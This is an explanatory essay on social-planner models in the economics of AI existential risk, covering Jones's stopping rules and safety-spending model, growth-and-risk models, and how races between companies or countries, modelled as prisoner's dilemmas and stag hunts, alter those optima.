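# The Social Planner Assumption in the Economics of AI Risk, and What Races Between Firms and States Change

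## What the social planner is and why the assumption is disputed

In economics, a social planner is an imagined decision-maker who controls a choice completely and picks whatever is best for everyone whose welfare is counted. To work out what the planner would choose, economists write down how good each outcome would be and what is physically possible, then look for the best outcome within those limits, called the planner's optimum.

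In recent years some economists and philosophers have reasoned this way about advanced artificial intelligence. AI may make people much richer and healthier. It may also kill everyone, if developers build systems that are more capable than people and have goals that conflict with human ones, and then lose control of them. Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Jones (2023) asked how much of that risk is worth accepting in exchange for faster economic growth. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asked when AI far beyond human ability should arrive, counting only the interests of people now alive. Both work out an answer as though a single decision-maker could set the pace of AI for the whole world, but a few rival companies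 and governments set it. The dispute is over whether such an answer can guide any of them.

### What the device assumes

In one of Jones's models, a planner adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive, year by year, and adopts AI if the total with AI, scaled down by the chance of extinction, is higher than the total without it. This makes three assumptions. First, there is one chooser, so nobody has to guess what anyone else will do. Second, the chooser has full control, so if the total is higher without AI, AI stops everywhere, at no cost and with nobody cheating. Third, there is one measure of welfare, so the planner can resolve disagreements between people by calculation.

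A social planner adds everyone's gains and losses into a single measure, even though people differ over which risks are worth taking. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth, and so would accept gambles that rich or very cautious people would refuse. Bostrom finds a similar split by age and health, since the old and the gravely ill gain most from an early arrival of advanced AI and the young can more easily wait. People fight over such differences in elections and courts.

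Ordinary words often hide the assumption. Jones asks under what conditions "we" should continue with AI or stop. The summary of his 2023 lecture by Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series, states explicitly that the social planner decides whether to use AI in both of his models. Houlden (2024), a summary for non-economists also titled *'The AI Dilemma'*, warns that "it is optimal to" is shorthand for what is optimal for a planner who decides on deployment and discounts the future at some stated rate.

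### Why economists start with a planner

One reason to assume a social planner is that economists need to know what would be best before asking how to achieve it. Judging that companies are developing AI too fast requires some idea of the right speed, which the planner's problem provides.

The other reason is the first welfare theorem. Suppose markets exist for everything people care about, everyone is well informed, each buyer and seller is too small to move prices, and no one's choices affect others except through prices. Then competition leads to an efficient outcome, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The intuition is that the price of a loaf covers the flour and the baker's time, so a shopper who weighs her enjoyment against the price also weighs it, without meaning to, against what other people give up to make the loaf.

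An economy can be efficient even if one person owns nearly everything, so an efficient outcome need not be fair. But, roughly speaking, each efficient outcome is one that some planner would choose, given the right weights on different people's welfare. So where the theorem's conditions hold, economists can use a planner's solution to predict what self-interested people will do without a planner. This is a large part of why economists use the planner so readily, and why the conditions matter so much when the subject is AI.

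Several of them fail. The first failure involves externalities, which are costs or benefits of a choice that fall on people other than the chooser. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while all three worked at OpenAI, gives the example of a recall of some 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake fault that could have hurt pedestrians as well as drivers. A serious AI accident could harm a large part of society that never bought the product. Future generations cannot sue or switch to a competitor. The damage may also be more than any company or insurer could pay, which limits how much the threat of a lawsuit can deter.

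Extinction is an odd case, because it would also kill the owners and staff of the company that caused it. They have every reason to fear it, and Askell and colleagues accept that a harm which reaches the company itself is not purely an externality. They add that the company may still give it too little weight. Some rough arithmetic shows by how much. A company with 10,000 owners and employees, in a world of eight billion people, would bear about one 800,000th of the deaths. If it counted only its own people, it would leave out nearly all of the loss. (Benefits can spill over too. If AI cures a disease, most of the people who gain will never own a share in the company.)

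The theorem also assumes many participants, but there are only a few at the front of AI development. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models only two states, on the grounds that so few places have the computing power and the talent. With so few players, each one's choice changes what the others will want to do.

In what Askell and colleagues describe as a technological race, the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first, so every month spent on safety testing also puts that reward at risk. This differs from a market like baking, where the second-best baker in a town still sells bread. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first does not always pay, since a later company can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some scholars think latecomers usually do better. They therefore analyze the more pessimistic cases, in which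 the first company has at least a moderate advantage.

Poor information makes all of this worse. Buyers cannot easily tell how safe an AI system is, and often its developer cannot either.

None of these failures is unique to AI. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but they do not race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already hold drug companies accountable for their failures much more than AI companies. Market failure therefore shows that nobody can count on competition to reach a planner's optimum, but it does not by itself show that the optimum is out of reach.

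### Two rivals and two games

When a few players watch each other, economists replace the planner with the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own choice, so it is stable but not necessarily good. Roussel and colleagues explain it with two friends who favour different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, so there can be more than one.

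Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose between keeping to a safe pace and racing. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. So A races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Both racing is the only Nash equilibrium. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it arises from an externality. When one company breaks away from mutual restraint, it gains 1 and its rival loses 3, but it has no reason to consider its rival's loss.

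The joint optimum is the choice that maximizes the competing players' total payoff, without counting anyone else's. Here, that means both hold back, for a total of 6. This may not be best for society. Askell and colleagues use the example of a price war, which hurts every company in it but mostly helps customers, and they note that antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from cooperating to escape one. Similarly, two AI companies that trusted each other perfectly would still choose the pace that was best for themselves. That pace might be too fast for society, since they would ignore most of the people at risk, or too slow, if they preferred high prices and less effort. The gap between what rivals do and what would be best for them jointly is therefore different from the gap between what is best for them jointly and what is best for everybody.

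A modest change to the payoffs gives a different game. Suppose that racing, by either company or by both, creates a danger that costs each of them a further 2 on average, because a disaster would hit both no matter whose system caused it. Taking 2 away wherever anyone races gives this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A races | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

A now does better by holding back if B holds back (3 instead of 2), but still does better by racing if B races (−1 instead of −2). Both companies holding back is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both racing. Restraint is therefore stable as long as each company expects the other to hold back. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt.

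How much trust does it take? Askell and colleagues give the general condition. Let *p* be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will hold back. Then A should hold back if its average payoff from doing so is higher than its average payoff from racing. With the numbers in the trust dilemma, that means

3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 2*p* − (1 − *p*),

which comes to *p* > 1/2. A has to think restraint by B more likely than not. If the shared danger costs each company 4 instead of 2, the same sum gives *p* > 1/4, so a bigger danger makes restraint possible on thinner trust. In the prisoner's dilemma no value of *p* is high enough, because A would race even if it were certain that B was holding back.

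In this example, raising the danger never removes the bad equilibrium. If B is racing, A faces the same danger whether or not it races, so it may as well race too. This assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the risk, which real rivals might well doubt.

People who write about AI disagree over which game describes the competition to build it. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their view, states would have reason to race only if they believed the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, but a system that powerful would also be the most likely to provoke a war or escape control. Bostrom is less hopeful. He warns that a pause could go wrong if an international agreement creates a prisoner's dilemma in which some parties cheat.

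Remarks by the heads of two leading companies leave it unclear whether AI companies face a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Taken at face value, his answer fits a trust dilemma, in which companies need only assurance about each other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that he would prefer a pause, but said that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to get. His concern with enforcement fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which companies need the threat of a penalty. Still, an answer on a conference stage is weak evidence of what a company would do if a rival stopped and it had a chance to take the lead.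 *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a later paper by the same two economists, grants that each company may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down. But it adds, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, that rivalry can also produce restraint when both sides want to avoid the same bad outcome.

### The objection in its strong and weak forms

The strong form of the objection to the planner models is that nobody faces the planner's choice. Each company or government chooses only its own speed of AI development, given what it expects from the others, and its best choice can be quite different from the planner's. In the trust dilemma, a planner who cared only about A and B would have both hold back. If A holds back while B races, A gets −2 instead of the −1 it would have got by racing, and its restraint makes the world no safer.

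Economists disputed the social planner assumption long before they applied it to AI, and James Buchanan and Harold Demsetz both made well-known criticisms of it. Holcombe (2019) directs the criticism at Paul Samuelson's classic theory of public goods, the goods that a whole population shares. Samuelson showed where markets fall short of the optimum, and Holcombe replies that this explains what governments will do only if the government is an "omniscient benevolent dictator".

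The weak form is that a planner's optimum is a fair benchmark but needs a second model beside it to show what rivals will actually do. Some papers already take this approach. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) mainly models a race, and it adds a benevolent planner to show that the race's outcome is inefficient. The planner faces no competitive pressure and deploys advanced AI only when the players' combined expected gain exceeds the expected loss from catastrophe. This is a joint optimum in the sense used above, although the paper calls the chooser a social planner. Such a benchmark can measure how far the rivals fall short of their own joint interest, but not how far that joint interest differs from everyone else's.

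People who build planner models mostly acknowledge that the planner's control over AI may not exist in reality. Jones writes in his conclusion that he is not offering a sharp answer on whether to shut AI down, "even setting aside the important issue of how that could be achieved". He says he aims to show how the answer changes with how the problem is set up. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* assumes that society can make a collective decision about AI, adds "(a big if!)", and defends the exercise as a concrete way to compare approaches. Bostrom goes furthest, saying that he has written as if the world had a knob for the date when AGI (AI with general abilities at about the human level) arrives, when in reality "nobody has full control over AGI timelines". He adds that the ideal date may be out of reach, or reachable only by methods that risk making the timing much worse, and concludes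 that his analysis does not imply any particular policy on its own.

Given concessions like these, the strong form of the objection does little to undermine the papers themselves. It is a bigger problem for a reader who takes one of their numbers as advice to a company or a country. In both games, for example, a planner looking after A and B would have both hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, they will do so only if something changes the payoffs, such as a fine of more than 1 on whoever races. In the trust dilemma, convincing evidence that the other has slowed down may be enough for each of them. A reader who knew only the planner's answer could not tell whether to work on changing the payoffs or on providing that evidence.

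## How planner models compute an optimal speed or level of risk

In the first model of *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones gives the planner a single choice, the length of time *T* for which the world runs an advanced AI. Running it makes people richer. If consumption per person starts at *c*₀ and grows at a rate *g*, it reaches

*c* = *c*₀ · exp(*gT*).

Running it may also kill everyone. Jones assumes a constant hazard rate *δ*, which is the probability of catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. The chance that humanity survives is then

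*S*(*T*) = exp(−*δT*).

For simplicity, Jones assumes that all of the growth and all of the danger arrive at once, and that anyone who survives consumes the same amount *c* forever. *T* therefore represents a choice of how hard to push the technology more than a length of time, although it is easier to discuss in years.

### The stopping rule

Let *u*(*c*) be the wellbeing that a person gets in a year from consuming *c*, with death counting as zero. For *N* people, and a planner who discounts the future at a rate *ρ*, expected welfare is

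exp(−*δT*) · (*N*/*ρ*) · *u*(*c*).

Suppose AI runs for a little longer. Per year of extra running, there is a probability *δ* of losing everything, which costs each person *δ* · *u*(*c*) on average. Consumption also rises by *gc*. If *u*′(*c*) is the wellbeing from one more unit of consumption, each person gains *g* · *c* · *u*′(*c*). The planner keeps going while the gain is larger than the cost, and stops when

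*δ* · *u*(*c*) = *g* · *c* · *u*′(*c*).

Dividing both sides by *δ* · *c* · *u*′(*c*) gives the stopping rule:

*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) · *c*).

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. *N* drops out because the same people enjoy the growth and face the danger, so a planner would stop at the same point for a million people as for eight billion. *ρ* also drops out, because both the gain and the loss last forever.

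In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6 today. Jones sets *g* at 10%, five times the US growth rate over the past 150 years. He tries hazard rates of 1% and 2%, which he calls "completely made up". At 1%, the expected loss from another year of AI is 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so the year is worth the risk. At 2%, the expected loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain, so the planner never switches AI on. The break-even hazard rate is about 1.7%.

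Even at 1%, the planner eventually stops AI. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and get less out of another dollar, so *v* rises. The planner stops AI when *v* has risen from 6 to *g*/*δ*, which is 10. How long this takes depends on the curvature of utility, *γ*, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more.

When *γ* is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. With today's consumption set to 1, *v* equals 6 + ln *c*. For *v* to reach 10, ln *c* has to reach 4, so consumption has to rise 55-fold. At 10% growth a year that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is exp(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

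When *γ* is 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, so *v* reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today. The table gives Jones's results for a hazard rate of 1%.

| Curvature *γ* | Years AI runs | Rise in consumption | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The optimal time to run AI shortens gradually as the hazard rate rises, though Jones reports only two rates, which give 40 years and none. With log utility and a hazard rate of 1.5%, the same formulas give a run of about 7 years and a total risk of 9.5%. At 0.5% they give 140 years and a total risk of 50%. So a planner with log utility accepts more total risk when AI is safer, because the optimal run is much longer. With *γ* at 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the hazard rate.

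### A one-time gamble

In his second model, Jones lets time pass normally and gives the planner a yes-or-no choice. Adopting AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, but with some probability it kills everyone immediately. The planner's cutoff, meaning the highest one-time risk worth taking, is

1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI),

where welfare is everyone's discounted wellbeing. With *γ* at 2 and Jones's other values, welfare comes to 325 without AI and about 342 with it, in the same arbitrary units. The ratio is 0.951, so the cutoff is 4.9%. Faster growth adds so little because wellbeing has a ceiling when *γ* is above 1, and with *γ* at 2 the average American is already six-sevenths of the way there. Even infinite consumption tomorrow would justify a risk of only 7.1%.

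Better health raises the cutoff far more than greater wealth does. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200. Welfare with AI then rises to about 458, and the cutoff rises to 29%. The ceiling doesn't limit the value of extra years of life, and a lower death rate directly offsets a risk of extinction, since both are chances of dying.

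| Curvature *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

A planner who cares more about the distant future is more cautious if AI brings only wealth. With *γ* at 2, discounting the future much less lowers the cutoff for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to 91%, because the planner now gives great weight to the later generations who would live longer.

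Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find a similar split in a model where the danger grows with consumption, up to a limit. When curvature is above 1, their planner tolerates very little existential risk, however large the boost to growth. When curvature is 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more, and the size of the boost matters.

The planner in Jones's model has no option to wait. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until safety work has reduced the risk, and he cites a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which a planner delays a technology whose harms are hard to reverse.

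### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming and asks how much income people should give up to make it less dangerous, rather than whether they should use it.

Jones starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. People in the United States responded by cutting back their economic activity, which reduced GDP by nearly 4%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones doesn't argue that 4% was the right amount to give up for Covid-19. He bases his own figures on the roughly $10 million that US agencies value a life at when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

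People would pay that much only if the money removed the whole risk. To allow for spending that works less well, Jones imagines one person who stands in for everybody, known as a representative agent. This person divides income between consumption and safety for about ten years, at the end of which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The best share of income to spend on safety, *s*, satisfies

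*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is about 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the product of these three numbers is 1.8%, so it would be worth spending a little under 2% of GDP to reduce the risk.

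Those inputs are deliberately cautious. In Jones's main case, the risk starts at 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would cut it to 0.75%, according to his August 2025 slides. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. In total, people would give up more than a year and a half of GDP to lower the chance of extinction by a third of a percentage point.

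Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values, including starting risks from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33% of them, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, optimal spending would fall to zero if the starting risk were 0.1%. These results leave out future generations, and including a future population the size of today's raises the average to 18.4%.

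For scale, 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who reported on this work for Stanford's business school. The weakest input is effectiveness because, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Jones's ranges for it are guesses, and a reader who thinks money can do little about the risk could reasonably conclude that the optimal spending is zero.

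Jones calls his main case selfish because it ignores future generations, but the decision is still collective. In his formula, the risk depends on the total spending of all *N* people, and the representative agent chooses for all of them. A person who paid alone would bear the full cost and get almost none of the benefit.

### Faster growth under the best safety policy

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, humanity faces no risk of extinction if the planner doesn't use AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, instead assume that existing technologies, such as nuclear weapons, could end civilization in any given year, so halting technological progress is dangerous too. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000.

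In their main model, technology *A* grows at a fixed rate that the planner does not choose. The planner chooses *x*, the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for it or by doing without profitable but dangerous methods of production. Consumption is *A* · *x*, and the hazard rate is

*δ* = *k* · *A*^*α* · *x*^*β*,

where *k* is a constant and *β* is larger than *α*, which is positive. If *x* stays the same, better technology makes the world more dangerous. But if people hold their consumption steady and put everything extra into safety, the danger falls.

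While people are poor, the planner sets *x* at 1 and lets the danger rise. Once they are rich enough, extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so the planner cuts *x* and the danger starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as a country gets richer. If *γ* is above 1, the danger falls fast enough to give humanity some chance of surviving indefinitely, but otherwise catastrophe is eventually certain.

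Faster growth helps in this model because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Faster growth also makes the future more valuable, which gives the planner a reason to be more careful now. In the paper's illustration, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and rises for another 25 years before it falls, and humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, mainly because humanity skips ten years of exposure to the hazard. This small gain comes from speeding up all technologies together, and a leap in AI alone could have a quite different effect.

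In the current version, posted in December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate that minimizes the total risk of catastrophe is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer, so the kind of tradeoff Jones studies does not arise.

The result is less clear when the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. If each dangerous experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, faster growth only brings the experiments forward and leaves the total risk unchanged. Jones's AI models work this way. If running many experiments at once is disproportionately dangerous, faster growth can add to the risk. Even then, the safest growth rate is above zero as long as existing technologies pose any danger, according to a passage from the current version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*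 (2026).

Much depends on the planner adjusting *x* as technology changes. The 2024 version includes an example in which safety measures instead improve on a fixed timetable, and the hazard rate at time *t* is *A* / (1 + *t*)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the total hazard over all time is 2, and humanity survives with probability exp(−2), or about 14%. If technology grows faster, as (1 + *t*) to the power 1.5, the total is infinite and the probability of survival falls to zero.

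Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that they assume optimal policy, and that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. They also say that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. 2PM, a commentary for business readers, mentions in passing that institutions have to respond rationally, but it goes far beyond what the paper supports when it tells executives that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure".

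Competition is an obvious reason policy might not be optimal. When Aschenbrenner posted an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, online in 2019, Carl Shulman objected that fear of being conquered can drive a country to build dangerous technology no matter how rich it is. Trammell, who had supervised the draft, suggested extending it to compare the best worldwide level of safety spending with the level separate countries would choose. A single planner still sets policy in the 2024 version.

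### Where the single decider enters

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the same *T* appears in the formulas for growth and survival, so it sets both income and danger for everyone. There is no separate *T* for each company or country. The second model replaces *T* with a single yes-or-no decision. The spending model uses one share of income, *s*, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use one *x* for the whole of civilization.

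Jones's formulas contain no second lab, so when his planner reaches the best *T* and stops, the danger from AI ends along with the growth. Nor does anyone who spends more on safety fall behind a competitor who spends less. Jones knows that real companies worry about this, and he told Gilson that AI labs face "a classic prisoner's dilemma".

Gan's model includes a rival, but only as a fixed deadline, so the rival neither speeds up nor slows down in response to what the leading lab does. His regulator controls the leading lab and wants to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI at close to 1%. It also can't let any stage of development arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. In his scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, so the deadline allows 30 months. Meeting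 the risk cap takes at least 17.2 of those months, even if the lab devotes all its computing power to safety research. The regulator can therefore meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. The deadline rules out plans that a planner with unlimited time could choose.

The models also spread gains and losses evenly. *N* cancels out of Jones's stopping rule only because each of the *N* people gets the same consumption and runs the same risk of dying. No one in these models owns the AI company and collects its profits while others bear most of the danger. Equal risk also explains why, as Jones notes, his planner treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Each person has a 10% chance of dying in either case.

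Finally, when the planner stops AI, the only cost is the growth that people give up. Jones's planner does not pay inspectors or compensate AI investors. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include a cost of safety, which counts the consumption lost through bans, but they assume that everyone obeys the bans. The spending model has no option to stop AI, but someone has to raise as much as 15.8% of GDP a year, and Jones includes no cost of collecting it. He ends that paper by asking what policies are called for, and raises the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, to pay for safety research.

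## What changes when the decider is one firm or one country

Suppose one country controls all advanced AI, has no competitor, and has a government that cares only about its own citizens. In Jones's first model, this government takes exactly the same risk as a planner who counts everyone, even though it ignores the deaths of foreigners.

Caring only about its own citizens doesn't by itself make a government run AI for longer or shorter than the planner would, as long as people everywhere gain and risk the same. Ignoring foreigners leaves out most of the deaths, but it also leaves out the same share of the people who would get richer, so population cancels out of the stopping rule. Even one selfish person with an average income would run AI for as long as the planner would.

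Population also cancels out in Jones's second model, the one-time gamble, because the cutoff depends on the ratio of two welfare totals. The discount rate does not cancel out. If AI makes consumption infinite at once and leaves death rates unchanged, and *γ* is 2, the highest acceptable risk is 7.1% for a planner who discounts the future at 1% a year. Jones's formula gives 10.7% for a government that discounts it at 5%, perhaps because it is thinking about the next election. In this case, a government that neglects later years accepts more risk, while neglecting foreigners leaves the cutoff unchanged.

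### A rich country and a poor one

Countries start from very different levels of consumption. Jones gives no figures for separate countries, so the figures below are new calculations from his formula. They use his 10% growth rate and set *γ* to 2, which makes *v* equal to 7*c* − 1, where *c* is 1 for the average American today.

At a hazard rate of 1%, the United States would run AI for 4.5 years and stop when *c* reaches 1.57. A country with a quarter of US consumption would have to become 6.3 times richer to reach that level, which would take about 18 years. At a hazard rate of 2%, AI should stop when *v* reaches 5, which corresponds to a *c* of 0.86. The United States is already past that point and would stop at once, but the poorer country would continue for about 12 years.

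| Who chooses | Years of AI at a 1% hazard rate | Years of AI at a 2% hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.5 | 0 |
| Country with half of US consumption | 11.5 | 5.4 |
| Country with a quarter of US consumption | 18.4 | 12.3 |
| Planner for the US and an equally populous country with a quarter of its consumption | 13.7 | 7.6 |

The formula works less well for the poorest country. It values a year of life there at only 0.75 years of consumption, and Jones notes that *v* should arguably never be below 1, since people would surely give up their consumption to stay alive to consume. This matters little for the stopping point, which depends on the value of life after people have become richer. The country with half of US consumption doesn't have this problem, and its stopping point still differs from that of the United States.

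The two governments could agree on every fact about AI and still want to run it for different lengths of time. A planner for both countries would choose a length between the two, closer to the poorer country's because extra consumption does more for poorer people, and neither government would want the result. At a hazard rate of 2%, running AI for the 12 years the poorer country prefers would expose everyone to a 22% chance of extinction. Even if Americans got the same 10% growth, their expected wellbeing would be about an eighth lower than without AI. The governments would still disagree under log utility, though the lengths would change. At a 1% hazard rate, the poorer country would then run AI for 54 years and the United States for 40.

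AI may also raise growth more in some countries than in others. If most of the profits went abroad and AI raised US growth to only 5%, the United States would want no AI, even at a hazard rate of 1%. It would still face the whole danger if another country went ahead.

Differences in income can't explain why so many leading AI companies are American, since by Jones's rule Americans should be among the most cautious people in the world. The explanation has to include what the companies themselves stand to gain.

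### A company with no competitor

Economists usually expect externalities to make an AI company move too fast. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies this argument to the risk that AI will pursue the wrong goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, applies it to AI systems that let people create intimate images of others without their consent.

But a company also ignores some of the benefits. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) work out whether the ignored harms or the ignored benefits matter more for a monopolist, before they add a second company. In their model, a new AI technology is unsafe with probability *λ*. If it is safe, the company earns a profit of 1 in each of two periods, and consumers gain *C*. If it is unsafe, it does harm *D*, of which the company pays only *L*.

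The company can release the technology immediately or spend the first period testing it. Testing never raises a false alarm, but it catches an unsafe technology only with probability *β*. If the company releases an unsafe technology, everyone finds out within the period, and the company can withdraw it before it does more harm.

Suppose both periods matter equally and testing catches more than half of unsafe technologies. Compared with testing first, immediate release brings one more period of profit if the technology is safe, which is worth 1 − *λ* on average. If the technology is unsafe, the company is certain to pay *L*, whereas after testing it would pay only if the test had missed the problem. That adds *λβL* to its expected costs. The company therefore releases immediately if

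*λ* < 1 / (1 + *βL*).

For society, the extra period is worth 1 + *C*, and the harm is *D*, so immediate release is best if

*λ* < (1 + *C*) / (1 + *C* + *βD*).

The two thresholds are the same only when *D*/*L* = 1 + *C*. Choi and colleagues also write this condition as

(*D* − *L*) / *L* = *C* / 1.

Whether the company moves too fast or too slowly depends on two ratios. The first is the harm it doesn't pay for, divided by its liability. The second is the benefit to consumers, divided by the company's profit. The company is too fast if the first ratio is larger and too slow if the second is larger.

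Invented numbers can illustrate both cases. Suppose consumers gain three times the company's profit (*C* = 3), the company's liability is 4, and testing catches 80% of unsafe technologies. The table shows how the best choice depends on the probability that the technology is unsafe.

| | Release immediately | Test first | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the company | below 24% | 24–56% | above 56% |
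| Best for society if the harm is 40 | below 11% | 11–33% | above 33% |
| Best for society if the harm is 8 | below 38% | 38–71% | above 71% |

The company pays 4 whether the harm is 40 or 8, so it behaves the same way in both cases. If the harm is 40, it moves too fast, and with a 20% chance that the technology is unsafe, it releases immediately when it should test. If the harm is 8, it moves too slowly because it ignores what people lose by waiting. With a 30% chance that the technology is unsafe, it spends a period testing a product that people would be better off having now.

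A liability of *D*/(1 + *C*) would lead the company to make the same choice as the social planner. This is 10 in the more dangerous case and 2 in the other, less than the full harm in both. A company liable for the full 40 in the more dangerous case would release immediately only if the risk were below 3%, because it would bear all of the harm and get a quarter of the benefit.

The two-period model does not fit human extinction, because nobody could withdraw the technology afterward, but the same condition applies if the company has only one chance to release the technology and cannot test it first. A company of 10,000 people, which would bear one 800,000th of the deaths, would make the same choice as the planner if it also received one 800,000th of the benefits. But if AI were worth $10 trillion a year to the world, that share would be $12.5 million a year, and a leading developer could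 expect far more.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a two-player version of this imbalance. Each player loses *D* in a catastrophe, so the planner counts a loss of 2*D*. The winner takes nearly all of the prize but bears only half of the loss. The paper therefore finds that even a player that fully accounts for its own loss deploys too early.

### Whether developers have enough to lose

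Extinction would also kill the people who run AI companies, and some commentators think that this is enough to make them careful.

*Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes 2024), a guide for donors, compares AI companies to chemical companies that pollute rivers. Matthew Barnett objected in a comment on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, that a polluter can leave the harm to others but an AI developer would die along with everyone else. He wrote that if developers were rational and fully informed, it isn't clear that they would have any incentive to race dangerously. He thought the main problem was ignorance, since nobody can easily predict what AI will do over several decades. Ignorance would call for research into AI's likely effects, whereas an externality such as pollution might call for a tax.

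Barnett returned to the argument in May 2025, in a comment on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, an essay arguing that AGI is not inevitable. This time he used Jones's model and added that the benefits would be shared as well as the danger, since higher incomes and medical breakthroughs would reach people far beyond the company that built AGI first. A company weighing its own risks and benefits therefore already takes into account much of what matters to society. If companies seem to be racing, Barnett argued, it is because they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much growth is worth.

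Jones's rule gives Barnett more support than he claimed. With *γ* at 2, someone who consumes ten times as much as the average American values a year of life at 69 years of consumption. For that person, 10% growth is worth the danger only if the hazard rate is below 0.14% a year, compared with 1.7% for the average American. At a hundred times the average, the limit is 0.014%. So a wealthy founder who cared only about consumption and staying alive should want AI to go more slowly than almost anyone else does. (With log utility the effect is much weaker, and the limit at ten times the average is 1.2%.)

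The obvious weakness is that founders may care about other things. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, describes someone deciding whether to deploy the largest AI model so far. This person thinks there is a 1% chance that the model threatens humanity, but calling off the project would badly damage their career. If stopping would end their career, it would be worth it only if they valued humanity's future at more than 100 times their career. Grace also points out that the catastrophe may come decades after the decision, when the person who took the risk has already enjoyed the rewards. Both problems can arise even when the decider has no competitors.

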